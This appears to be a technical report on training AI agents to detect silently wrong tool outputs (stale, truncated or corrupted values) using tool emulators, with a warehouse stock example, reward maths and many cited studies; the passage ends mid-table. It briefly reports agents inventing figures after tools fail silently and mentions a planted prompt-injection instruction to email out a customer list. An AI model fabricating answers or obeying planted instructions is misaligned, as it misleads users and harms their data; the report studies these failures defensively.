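# Training AI agents to verify tool outputs that are wrong without an error message

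## Agents, tools and emulated environments

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, such as search engines, databases, company software or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, other software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model reads that text before deciding on its next step. An agent can choose the right tool, fill in the request correctly and still fail because the result is wrong.

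An overt tool failure produces a timeout, an exception or an error code, whereas a silent wrong output looks like any other result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the agent receives. A timeout or a rejected argument gives it an error string, while silent corruption gives it a value with the same type and shape as the real one but the wrong content. Silent failures also occur outside fault-injection experiments. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, finds them throughout the chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool, so repairing the tool alone will not always help.

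One possible remedy is to train agents on deliberately corrupted tool outputs. A tool emulator, meaning a program or language model that answers the agent's calls in place of the real tool, can supply these outputs in large numbers. This raises the questions of whether such training teaches an agent to cross-check, that is, to gather or compute further evidence about whether an output is right, and how the training environment's builders can keep the corruptions detectable by a careful agent.

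### The agent loop

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training tool-using agents, describes the loop formally. At each step, the model has a history *h*, which holds the user's request and everything that has happened since. The model generates reasoning *z* from *h*, then an action *a* from *h* and *z*. If the action is a tool call, the tool returns an observation *r*, the software appends *r* to the history, and the model starts again from the longer history. If the action is a reply to the user, the turn ends.

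Nothing in this loop guarantees that *r* is true. The loop adds the observation to the history as text, alongside the user's request and the model's earlier reasoning, and every later step uses the full history.

For example, a warehouse starts with 500 units of a product and ships 120, then 238, leaving 142. An agent has to report the current stock. It knows the starting count and has a stock tool that returns a number and a log that lists shipments.

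| Kind of output | What the agent reads | Stock that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return (the tool works) | Stock tool: 142. Log: 120, 238 | 142 |
| Stale output | Stock tool: 380 | 380 |
| Truncated output | Log: 120, with the second entry missing | 380 |
| Corrupted value | Stock tool: 412 | 412 |

The figure of 380 was correct between the two shipments, but 412 was never correct. The stale count and the shortened log both happen to give 380, so an agent that encountered both errors at once and compared them would wrongly treat that figure as confirmed.

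### How an early error spreads

Suppose the agent reads a stock count of 380 and then receives an order for 200 units. It accepts the order, reserves the stock, books a truck and tells the customer that the goods will leave tomorrow. Each action is sensible if the count is right, and each adds a line to the history that is based on that count. By the time somebody counts 142 units on the shelf, the original reading is many steps back and everything after it seems to support it.

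Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for this pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents divide up a task. In the larger of their two collections (88 runs), the first fault occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 percent of the run's length. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong belief and reused it. In 68 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Even when agents noticed trouble, their new plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

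These numbers come from annotation by a language model, and Wang and colleagues have no figures yet on how far human annotators would agree with it. Only 8 of the failures began in a tool interface or the outside environment. The largest groups began with bad decisions by the agents (40 runs) or with facts they had made up (25). The study is therefore evidence about how long a wrong belief persists once it is in the history, whatever its source.

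*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) comes closer to the case of a faulty tool. It gave agents retail tasks in an environment of 1,665 tools and replaced some of the tools on the solution path with broken ones. Some returned an explicit error and others silently returned a useless value. With silent failures, 11.99 percent of the agents' attempted tool calls contained a value taken from an unreliable tool, compared with 9.67 percent with explicit failures. Accuracy was also lowest under silent failures for every model in that comparison. The difference in reuse is modest, and some of the silent failures were crude, such as a refund status of "tuna". An agent has much less reason to suspect a wrong but believable value, such as a stock count of 380.

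There is some evidence that failures can be predicted early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier only surface features of the first tool interaction, such as the word overlap between the question and the result. On held-out cases, the classifier could predict which runs would later fail. This does not show that the agent could have used the same clues, but it suggests that a check soon after the first tool result might work.

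### Tool emulators

Training an agent means running the loop a very large number of times, and live tools are poorly suited to this. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites web search services that take two to three seconds per query and limit users to, for example, 100 queries a minute. At that limit a million queries take about a week, and reinforcement learning can require millions. Providers also charge for calls, and engineers have to keep each connection working as the services change. Calls can also change real data, and few companies would let a half-trained agent practise on their stock records.

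With an emulator, the agent writes the same request and receives text in the same format, but no real service produces the response. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes two ways to build one. A program can run the calls against a stored state such as a small database, which normally takes substantial manual work to construct, or a language model can write a plausible response to each call. *PhGPO* (2026) uses the second method, giving the model the tool's name and description, the call's arguments, the user's request and a shortened history of recent calls. For a collection of more than 5,000 tools, Zhang and colleagues combine methods, replaying a recorded output when the agent's call exactly matches a recorded one and having a language model write the response otherwise.

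*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) presented ToolEmu, an early emulated environment built for testing agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, it let evaluators look for risky agent behaviour without any actual tool infrastructure.

Later work used emulators for training. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to answer the agent's calls. The prompt for o4-mini contains the tool specifications, the expected output format, the history so far and one sample run. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini also judges the result and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. On OfficeBench, a set of office-software tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way solved 64.7 percent of the tasks involving two applications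 and 34.5 percent of those involving three. The same model trained in the real environment solved 60.8 and 28.6 percent.

Somewhat surprisingly, the emulator did better than the real software. Li and colleagues point to a case in which the real software returned a fixed, terse failure message, whereas the emulator returned an explanation that the agent's proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such explanations are useful for learning to schedule meetings, but an emulator that is supposed to fail silently should not give them, because a silent wrong output doesn't tell the agent what went wrong.

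In a second example from the same work, an agent asked for a customer's details, and the emulator, which had no such record, made up a plausible address, date of birth and payment method. An invented customer may do no harm in ordinary training, but to train an agent to catch wrong outputs, someone has to decide the true values beforehand. Unless the environment stores a figure of 142, for example, a reading of 380 isn't wrong, and a judge has no basis for marking it down.

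Emulators also make unintended errors. Ren and colleagues trained agents with GTM, a small language model that imitates tools, and compared them with agents trained on the real tools. For a search tool, GTM cut the time per training step from 661 seconds to 105, and the best validation score was 0.418, compared with 0.424 for the real tool. For a retrieval tool unlike any in GTM's training data, accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which Ren and colleagues attributed to accumulating errors. When they used GTM for only the first 30 steps and then switched to the real tool, the agent finished at 0.41, about the same as when it trained on the real tool throughout. Unintended errors in an emulator can therefore ruin training, which is a reason to keep deliberate errors few, known and recorded.

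Emulators exist because of speed and cost, but control matters more for training agents to catch wrong outputs. A company cannot easily make its live inventory service return the stock count from before the second shipment in only one training episode. An emulator can do this with instructions or a few lines of code, and the builder still knows the correct count. The builder can also vary the difficulty. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes an environment that runs entirely on a freely available model with 8 billion parameters and adjusts the difficulty of tasks as the agent improves. A similar adjustment could control how often wrong outputs appear or how hard they are to spot.

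### Learning from outcomes

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The learning is outcome-based when the score depends only on how the attempt ended. In the warehouse example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reporting 142 and 0 for reporting anything else. The agent can learn to check the shipment log from these rewards alone if checking it leads to 142 more often than trusting the stock tool does.

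The score can come from a fixed rule or from a language model acting as judge. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based verifier to grade each attempt at a mathematics problem, while Simia uses a language model. Either way, a raw score of 1 or 0 is hard to interpret alone, because success on an easy task means less than success on a hard one, so the training procedure needs a baseline.

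Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheap way of getting one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops the second model. The agent attempts the same task *G* times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt *i*, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

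$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt *i* and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the attempt's behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model.

In an example with eight attempts at the warehouse task and a stale stock tool, six agents report 380, while two consult the full log and report 142. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces each of the two successful attempts more strongly than it discourages each of the other six.

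With outcome rewards, GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so the decisive look at the log gets no more credit than a pointless search in the same run. Over many groups the pointless steps should average out, because they turn up in failures too. Zhang and colleagues compared rewards for whole runs, single turns and single steps. The finer schemes learned faster at first but then collapsed earlier and more severely, while performance with whole-run rewards kept improving. They attribute the collapse to noise from the emulated tools and the judge, which dividing by the standard deviation can amplify.

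That division also gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share *p* of successes, the advantage of a success is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A single success among 16 attempts gets about 3.87, more than twice the figure in the warehouse group. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail receive extra weight. The bias could help an agent that almost never cross-checks, because the one attempt that did check would be strongly reinforced, but a lucky guess would be reinforced just as strongly.

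When all the rewards in a group are equal, they don't change the model. If all eight agents report the wrong figure of 380, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and every advantage is zero.

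## What makes a tool output silently wrong

Before a reward can favour 142 over 380, somebody has to decide which tool outputs count as wrong. An emulator can alter an output in countless ways, and many of the alterations would either give themselves away or make no difference to the task. A silent wrong output differs from the clean return, the output of a working tool, and it meets three conditions:

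1. It is well formed. It has the structure of a normal result, and its values are ones that the tool could plausibly return.
2. It carries no error signal, such as an error code, an exception or a notice that the result is old or incomplete.
3. Its error matters to the task.

The "output" here is the text that the agent reads, so an error counts whether it comes from the tool, the formatter (the code that turns the tool's result into text), or the harness (the software that runs the agent and passes results to the model). For example, a tool may fetch the right stock count, but the formatter or the harness can still leave something out.

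A stock count of 380 meets the first condition, but the refund status "tuna" from the retail experiments does not, because no refund has that status. A shipment log that ends with "showing 1 of 2 entries" fails the second condition, because the agent then knows that an entry is missing.

### When an error matters

For the third condition, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, give a formal threshold. Their example is a household robot that has to find a tomato. If its object detector labels the tomato as an apple, the robot fails, but a mislabelled loaf of bread in the same picture hardly affects the task. They write *o* for the tool's output, *o\** for the correct output, *d* for the distance between them and *ŷ* for the agent's final answer:

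$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\implies\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Here $s_{\text{task}}$ is the agent's score on the task, and ε is the largest output error that doesn't lower this score. If the output differs from the correct one by more than ε, the agent scores lower than it would have with the correct output. Smaller errors don't require intervention.

If the warehouse agent has to report the stock, ε is zero, because any wrong count makes the report wrong. If it has to decide whether to accept an order for 200 units, it will decline whether it reads 130 or the correct 142, but a reading of 380 would lead it to accept an order that the warehouse can't fill.

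The formula doesn't specify which distance to use, and plain subtraction is sometimes a bad choice. If the true count is 201 and the tool returns 199, the error is only 2 units, but the agent turns away an order for 200 that it could have filled. If the true count is 142 and the tool returns 12, the error is 130 units, but the agent still correctly declines the order. The distance has to reflect how the task uses the value. In an environment with a known rule for the right answer, the builder can apply the rule to both values and see whether the answer changes.

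The score also depends on the agent. An agent that always consults the full shipment log would do equally well with 380 and 142, so under a literal reading of the formula, there would be no error for that agent to catch. For building a training environment, it makes more sense to ask what would happen to an agent that accepted the output without checking it.

### Stale outputs

A stale output was once correct, as the count of 380 was, but the tool presents it as current. Some details, such as the product name and location, may still be right. The parts of a stale output usually agree with each other because they came from the same moment, so checking the output against itself is unlikely to help. A date may reveal the fault, for example if the newest entry in a list is older than an event the agent knows about, and so may a disagreement with a second source that is up to date. If the output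 is only a number, its text may give no sign that it is stale.

AI search services, which agents can call as tools, often return stale data. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how stale, using eight public web addresses that each return a steadily rising value, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked four companies' services for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days. Because the values only rise, they could date an old one exactly against a log of the live values. On most addresses, the median answer from Google was almost current, while OpenAI's was about one hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

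The log recorded the live values every five minutes, so it can't measure shorter delays. Anthropic's figure is the time since its tool last fetched the page, while the other three figures are the time since the reported value stopped being current. Chen and colleagues left out one address for Anthropic, whose tool refused to open it, and one for Google. They call the results a snapshot because Anthropic changed how it handled some pages during the study.

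Ordinary web pages were much harder to judge. For 90 frequently changing homepages, the researchers asked each question twice, once with the normal address and once with an altered address that forces a fresh fetch. They counted the normal-address answer as stale if only the fresh one matched the live page. Anthropic had 20 stale answers and 3 cases where only the normal-address answer matched, which is clear evidence of staleness. OpenAI had 10 stale answers and 9 reverse cases, so those 10 could just as well come from the model quoting the wrong passage. Without a retrieval time, an outside observer often can't tell whether an answer is outdated or mistaken.

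A service can also answer from an old version of a page after fetching the new one. On pages that the researchers controlled, OpenAI's service did this in about 60 percent of follow-up answers. The researchers suspect that it answers from a stored copy and uses the fetch to update that copy for the next question, but they could not inspect the service to check.

### Truncated outputs

Every item in a truncated output may be correct, but the output looks complete, so the reader draws the wrong conclusion from what is missing.

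*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for the year 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and the formatter began its text with "Found 20 document(s)". The tool had found 20 documents, but an agent with no access to the database or the code had no reason to think there were more. For 90 different years, the archive had more matches than the tool could return at once.

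Truncated output can leave traces. One is a round number of results. Twenty is a typical limit on search results, so exactly 20 matches for one year after another would be suspicious. Another is a total that doesn't match the entries. If a warehouse log lists total shipments of 358 units at the top but its only entry is for 120, something is missing. This clue disappears if the total is recalculated after the truncation.

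Truncation can also make something appear not to exist. Another tool in the same system returned the message "Searched the FULL text" when it found no match, although it had searched at most the first million characters of each field. The archive had 14 documents with longer transcripts, and in 7 of them at least one word first appeared beyond the limit. In one query that Jeffries reproduced, the word began at character 1,000,072.

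In both cases the formatter caused the problem, but the harness can also cut a result after the tool has formatted it correctly. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studies an agent that diagnoses computer faults from recordings of operating system activity. Across 720 evaluation runs, the harness cut off 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, at a fixed length. The model had plenty of room for the rest, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75 percent of the available space.

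A cut like this removes whatever comes last. In the results that were cut, one list reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls and another in 4.7 percent. When Sehgal and colleagues applied the same cut to a recording from a real deployment, it kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which contained the evidence of the fault.

However, all 3,827 cut results were invalid JSON. JSON is a text format for structured data in which brackets have to match, so any program that tried to parse these results would report an error. Strictly speaking, they therefore fail the first condition. The harness reported no error because a language model reads whatever text it receives, but a careful agent could notice the missing bracket. The study is good evidence that harnesses discard data without notice, but weaker evidence about losses that leave a well-formed result.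 It also doesn't establish how much the cuts lowered the agent's accuracy, since in controlled runs they mostly led to extra tool calls.

Plain text can still look well-formed after a tool cuts it, because it has no brackets to break. Jeffries found that a file-search tool in Hermes, a popular open-source agent system, cut matching lines at 500 characters and left no marker. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's search service used only the first half megabyte of a long web page and did not tell the user. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build harnesses, and found that two had a general-purpose truncation function that ignores the structure of the data. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of anything longer than 20,000 characters. They found only one truncation function that removed whole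 lines and reported the removal.

### Corrupted values

A corrupted value, such as a wrong stock count of 412, was never correct for the request. The fields around it are usually still correct, which makes it somewhat more believable. It can be detected when it doesn't add up with other figures, falls outside a known range or contradicts another record.

Sun and colleagues corrupted a calculator's output by changing a digit, changing the size of the number or reversing its sign, so that 25 became 21, 205 or −25. A reader can catch some of these errors without redoing the calculation. For example, the product of 120 and 131 must be positive, exceed 10,000 and end in zero, but an answer with only a middle digit changed would still meet all three conditions.

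Deployed services also produce corrupted values when they ignore part of a request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and the same filtered query with two or three plausible but wrong names for the filter. For at least one wrong name, 10 of the 15 reported success and returned exactly the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Three silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typing error. Some also returned fewer records than requested. In total, 11 of the 15 showed at least one silent fault.

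Such a count is correct for a search without the filter. The agent can detect this only by making another call with the filter removed and getting the same count. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the size range was written as "51,200". When the range was written as "51-200", the search returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size range. Li and colleagues consider an unfiltered count more dangerous than an empty result, which looks odd to a careful reader.

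The type of fault may also affect how easily software can recognise it. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and Yao (2026) compared the likelihood of a returned text given only the tool's expected format with its likelihood given the whole history of the run. Signals based on these likelihoods clearly detected incomplete results, but only some direct inconsistencies. Signals based on the agent's next action showed how strongly the fault changed the agent's decision. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reliable diagnosis has to combine several signals.

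### Related failures

Several other failures can lead to the same wrong answer, but they call for different remedies.

| Failure | Warehouse example | Why the output is not silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overt failure | The stock tool returns "request timed out" | The agent knows that it has no count |
| Badly posed call | The agent asks about the wrong product and gets that product's true count | The tool answered the call correctly |
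| Fabrication | The tool returns no count and the agent reports 300 | The number came from the agent |
| Outdated memory | The agent read 380 before the second shipment and uses it again afterwards | The output was correct when the agent received it |
| Planted instruction | A product description tells the agent to email out the customer list | The harm comes from obeying a command, not from believing false data |

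Overt failures are the easiest to distinguish from silent ones. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the result of an agent's first tool call with one of six errors, including a timeout, a server error, malformed data and a rate-limit error. An agent got full credit if it then retried with the correct tool. A stale stock count gives the agent no such signal to retry, and a second call may return the same wrong number.

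An error message can be out of date. Chen and colleagues made web pages fail and then repaired them, and Anthropic's service kept reporting the pages as broken for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours. The message was false, but it still counts as an overt failure because it showed that the agent didn't have the page.

Badly posed calls are harder to separate from tool errors. Sun and colleagues treat a tool's output as accurate only if the call, the context and the tool are all correct, so they count a bad call as one source of wrong outputs. For training an agent to verify its tools, it is more useful to compare the output with what a working tool would have returned for the same call. An agent that asks the stock tool about the wrong product needs to correct its request, not doubt the tool.

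In the Pilsudski system, document numbers and scan numbers were both plain integers, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item. An agent cited a document number as a scan number, which produced a valid-looking reference to the wrong item. A scan tool that receives such a number is working correctly when it returns that scan. The fault was in the previous step's output, which included the number without labeling its type.

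It is harder to say whether the people-search service was wrong. It labelled vice presidents "vp", so a search for "vice_president" returned zero results with a success code. That was arguably correct, since none of its records uses that label, but Li and colleagues think a working service should reject a term it doesn't recognise. In their tests of deliberately altered calls, services returned an error in all 111 cases where a program could check the rule for a valid value. Where only a written description gave the rule, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. (Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose gateway carried all these calls, and the sample contains only services available through it.) The question has no general answer, so the builder of an environment should specify how each tool must handle an unknown value.

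Fabrication can follow directly from a silent failure. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on tasks where the search had silently failed, the final answer contained an invented figure in 12 percent of cases. One of the addresses in the staleness study reports the time of recent earthquakes. Google's attempts to fetch the page failed every time, but its model still gave times. These times matched the moment the question was asked, except that the year was two to four years too early, and the address had never returned any of them. Inside Google's service, this looks like fabrication, but for an agent that called the service as a tool, it would be a tool error, because the agent would receive a corrupted value.

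An attacker can also cause a silent wrong output. If an attacker changes a stock figure from 142 to 412, the new figure counts as a corrupted value because the definition doesn't depend on why the value is wrong. If the attacker instead plants an instruction in an otherwise accurate page, the agent needs to ignore the instruction, and cross-checking the page's figures would not protect it.

### Hard cases

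An empty result such as "No matching orders" is correct if there are no matching orders, but silently wrong if the tool searched only half the orders and missed a match. OpenClaw, another popular open-source agent system, had a tool that reported a message as not found when the message was just older than the recent history it searched. Its maintainers have since accepted a correction from Jeffries. The text alone doesn't show whether an empty result is correct, so a training environment has to take the label from its own stored data.

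A rounded number is wrong only if the tool is supposed to be exact. If the stock tool is documented as rounding to the nearest ten, 140 is the clean return for 142 units, and an agent that needs the exact count has to get it elsewhere. If the tool normally gives exact counts, 140 is an error, and whether it matters depends on ε. The error matters for an order of 141 units but not for one of 200.

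Estimates raise the same issue. An early draft of one formatter in the Pilsudski system gave a word's location as "page 8 of 14" without indicating that it had estimated the page from the word's position in the text. A reviewer caught this before the code went into use. Some of these estimates would have been right by luck, and only those that gave the wrong page would have been silently wrong outputs.

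A cached value, meaning a stored copy that a service reuses, is not silently wrong if the service discloses its age. "380 units at 9:00" is true even if the warehouse now holds 142. In the study of search services, only Anthropic's programming interface reported when it had fetched a page, although its copies were also the oldest. A developer's program can read that time, but the person who reads the final answer doesn't see it, so the same outdated value can be silently wrong for that person but not for the program. When training an agent, an outdated value counts as silently wrong only if the agent itself can't see its age.

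Even when a tool output discloses an error, the agent may not take it into account. Jeffries gave models the same tool results in their original wording and in repaired wording that added the missing information. For estimated page numbers, the number of answers with unsupported claims fell from 120 of 120 to 24. For document numbers that models mistook for scan numbers, it fell only from 120 to 113. The repaired wording sometimes also told the model how to handle the information, so disclosure alone may not fully explain the improvement.

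In this report, a wrong output counts as silently wrong only if the error is harmful, regardless of its size. This definition is narrower than that of Dip and colleagues, who count any response that reports success but doesn't answer the request. An error that is harmless at one step can still cause harm later, because the value stays in the agent's history. If a tool reports 130 units in stock instead of 142, the error makes no difference to an order for 200, but the agent will mistakenly refuse a later order for 135. The builder therefore has to judge the error against the whole task, including any later step that may reuse the value.

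## How an emulator produces stale, truncated and corrupted outputs

An emulator first determines what a working tool would return, then makes that output wrong without adding an error message, and records both versions.

### The procedure

```
Before the episode, write a plan:
    which call to corrupt, fault type, severity, duration

For each call the agent makes:
    clean = result of the call on the true state
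    if the plan does not cover this call, or clean is an error:
        return clean
    wrong = transform(clean, fault type, severity)
    if wrong is malformed, implausible or harmless:
        log "no fault inserted"
        return clean
    log the call, clean, wrong and the plan    # hidden from the agent
    return wrong
```

In the warehouse example, the true state is a small database with the starting count and the two shipments. When the agent calls the stock tool, the emulator computes the clean return, 500 − 120 − 238 = 142.

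The fault has to affect a call that the answer depends on. To find one, the builder can solve the task once with clean tools and note which outputs went into the answer, such as the stock count but not the warehouse's address. An agent may still make different calls from the builder's. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents in an environment called RetryRealistic, on tasks with files, databases and a small web server. Each task specifies the target call by its tool and, if necessary, a fragment of its arguments, and the fault occurs on the first call that matches. In 118 of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made a matching call. To measure the true injection rate, a builder should therefore count the faults that agents encountered, rather than the faults planned.

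Each fault type needs a different transformation:

- For a stale output, the emulator runs the same call on an earlier state. Before the second shipment, the answer was 500 − 120 = 380. This requires a history of past states, and it only works if something relevant has changed since then.
- For a truncated output, the emulator deletes the second entry from the shipment log and recalculates any total that the log shows.
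- For a corrupted value, the emulator can swap the first two digits of 142, which gives 412.

Severity means how old the stale state is, how many entries are missing from a truncated output, or how much a corrupted value differs from the original. The builder can keep severity fixed or adjust it as the agent improves.

The emulator then checks the result. A count has to be a whole number, and in this warehouse it can't exceed 500, because no new stock has arrived. A corrupted count of 1,420 would fail this check. The error also has to matter to the task. For example, a count of 124 instead of 142 would make no difference to an order for 200 units.

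Without such checks, some faults fire without changing the output. The "partial success" fault in RetryRealistic drops rows from a query result or rescales the numbers in a web response. It fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, because the output was a single row, an error message or a web response without numbers. Kaynar and colleagues include these 84 runs in their results, which therefore probably understate how often this fault misleads agents.

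The agent must not have access to the log, which takes some care to ensure when the agent has a tool for reading files or running shell commands. The grader uses the log to look up the true value, and the builder uses it to find which episodes contained a fault and which call delivered it.

### Corrupting search results, summaries and calculations

Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) worked out these steps in detail for three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents for the first) and a code executor that runs the agent's programs. They built the faults to test 14 existing models, but a training environment could use the same designs. They call the clean condition P0 and the corrupted ones P1 to P3. The labels mean something different for each tool.

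| Tool | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the correct one | The correct answer to an unrelated question | An invented name, or an absurd number or date |
| Sub-agent | A false claim replaces a main claim of the summary | A false claim joins the original ones | None |
| Code executor | Numbers change by a factor of 1.01 to 2 | Numbers change by a factor of 2.01 to 101 | None |

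For the search tool, each of 418 factual questions has a fixed wrong answer for each condition. Fourteen yes-or-no questions were left out because they don't allow several distinct wrong answers. When the agent searches for the German chancellor, the results give the former chancellor Olaf Scholz under P1, the number 11 under P2 and the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" under P3. The invented names are built from pools of syllables that follow real naming conventions, and a language model checked that no such person exists. For numbers and dates, P3 uses values such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

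The agent writes its own search queries, and a real search service returns up to five results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna then rewrites the relevant titles and passages to support the wrong answer, leaving unrelated results and the relevance scores unchanged. If none of the results mentions an answer, the model adds the wrong one to the most relevant result. The web addresses need editing too, because an address can contain the correct name. Finally, a program checks that the wrong answer is present and discards any result that still contains the correct one in any of its listed spellings.

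Agents did not always receive the planted wrong answer. In an additional test with 90 questions, Grok 4.6 received it in every run, but Claude Sonnet 5 received it in only 60 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the adoption rate for searches only from runs in which the wrong answer appeared in a tool response.

Some of these outputs are too implausible to count as silent wrong outputs in the strict sense. Olaf Scholz as chancellor is a good example of a stale output, but the number 11 as chancellor is not even the right kind of answer, and the year 54543 is also implausible. Such outputs are useful for testing whether agents notice glaring errors, but an agent trained mainly on them would get little practice with believable ones.

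The sub-agent's five-sentence summaries cover 45 documents: 15 well-known older papers, 15 papers that appeared after the models' training data ends, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, a model design built on a mechanism called attention. The P1 version of its summary replaces attention with convolution, an older technique. The P2 version keeps the true statements and adds a false one, that the paper shows the Transformer is good at summarising documents.

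Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, drafted the summaries. Automatic checks required each corrupted version to have exactly one edit, five sentences and between 90 and 160 words. It also had to keep at least 85 percent of the original's content words under P1 and 92 percent under P2. An edit that only changed a number didn't count for P1, and a claim added for P2 could not already appear in the clean summary or the paper's abstract. The researchers then read all 90 corrupted summaries.

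For the code executor, the corruption is a formula. When the agent's program runs successfully, the emulator replaces every number *o* in the printed output with

$$o' = s \, r^{d} \, o, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

Here *p* sets the size of the error. The exponent *d* is either +1, which multiplies the number by *r*, or −1, which divides it by *r*, and *s* is either +1, which keeps the sign, or −1, which reverses it. Suppose the program prints 142 and *p* is 25, so that *r* is 1.25. The four possible results are:

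| | Sign kept (*s* = +1) | Sign reversed (*s* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied (*d* = +1) | 177.5 | −177.5 |
| Divided (*d* = −1) | 113.6 | −113.6 |

Under P1, *p* lies between 1 and 100, and under P2 it lies between 101 and 10,000. With a *p* of 400, for example, 142 becomes 710 or 28.4. The emulator draws *p* uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so under P1 a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. About half of the P1 errors therefore change the size of the number by no more than 10 percent. The 300 arithmetic problems are split evenly among the four combinations of direction and sign. If a corrupted number rounds to the correct answer at three decimals, the emulator draws *p* again. Programs that crash return their original error message.

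Because every number in the output changes by the same factor, some relations between the numbers still hold. If a program prints 120, 238 and their sum 358, the agent reads 150, 297.5 and 447.5, which still add up. Products no longer match. If a program prints 12, 12 and their product 144, the agent reads 15, 15 and 180, but 15 times 15 is 225. An agent that suspected the tool could also run a program that prints the number 1, and the output, 1.25, would reveal the fault and its exact size.

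None of the three designs produces a truncated output, but partial success in RetryRealistic does, at least for query results. In one run, an agent that received half of the rows added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The transformation is simple, but it depends on the structure of the output. A program can easily drop rows from a table, whereas a news article has no natural unit that a program could remove unnoticed.

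### Rules or a language model

The code executor alters its output using only a rule, while the search tool uses a language model to rewrite the text. A rule takes little compute and is repeatable, and the log can record exactly what it did. However, a rule applies regardless of what a number means. Multiplying every number works for the output of an arithmetic program, but on a web page it would also change years, page numbers and postcodes. Applied to the stock tool, it could give 177.5 units, which no working tool would return.

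A language model can make a change fit the surrounding text. If a search result about the chancellor has a headline, two sentences and a pronoun that all have to match, a find-and-replace rule will probably leave something inconsistent, while a good model usually won't. But a model may alter something it should have left alone, leave the correct answer in, or word the same change differently each time. Its edits could also share a recognisable style, and an agent in training might learn to spot that style instead of checking facts.

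Yang and colleagues fix the wrong answer beforehand, use the model only to write it into the text, and check the result with a program. This is sensible because errors in the choice of value would do the most harm to grading, and a model is most useful for wording. The program searches for known spellings of the correct answer, so it could still pass a sentence that reveals the truth another way, such as by giving the date on which the current chancellor took office.

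Reading every text by hand also becomes impractical as the environment grows. Three people can review 90 summaries, but reinforcement learning may need millions of tool outputs. Rules will often be enough for structured data such as stock counts and shipment logs. For prose, a model can write a limited set of corrupted texts, which the builder reviews once and reuses, as Yang and colleagues did with the summaries.

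### How long a fault lasts

If the agent reads the wrong count of 380 and asks again, the emulator's reply should depend on the fault's persistence, meaning how many calls and tools the fault affects.

| Persistence | Second call to the stock tool | Shipment log | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 142 | 120, 238 | Repeating the call |
| One source | 380 | 120, 238 | Consulting the log |
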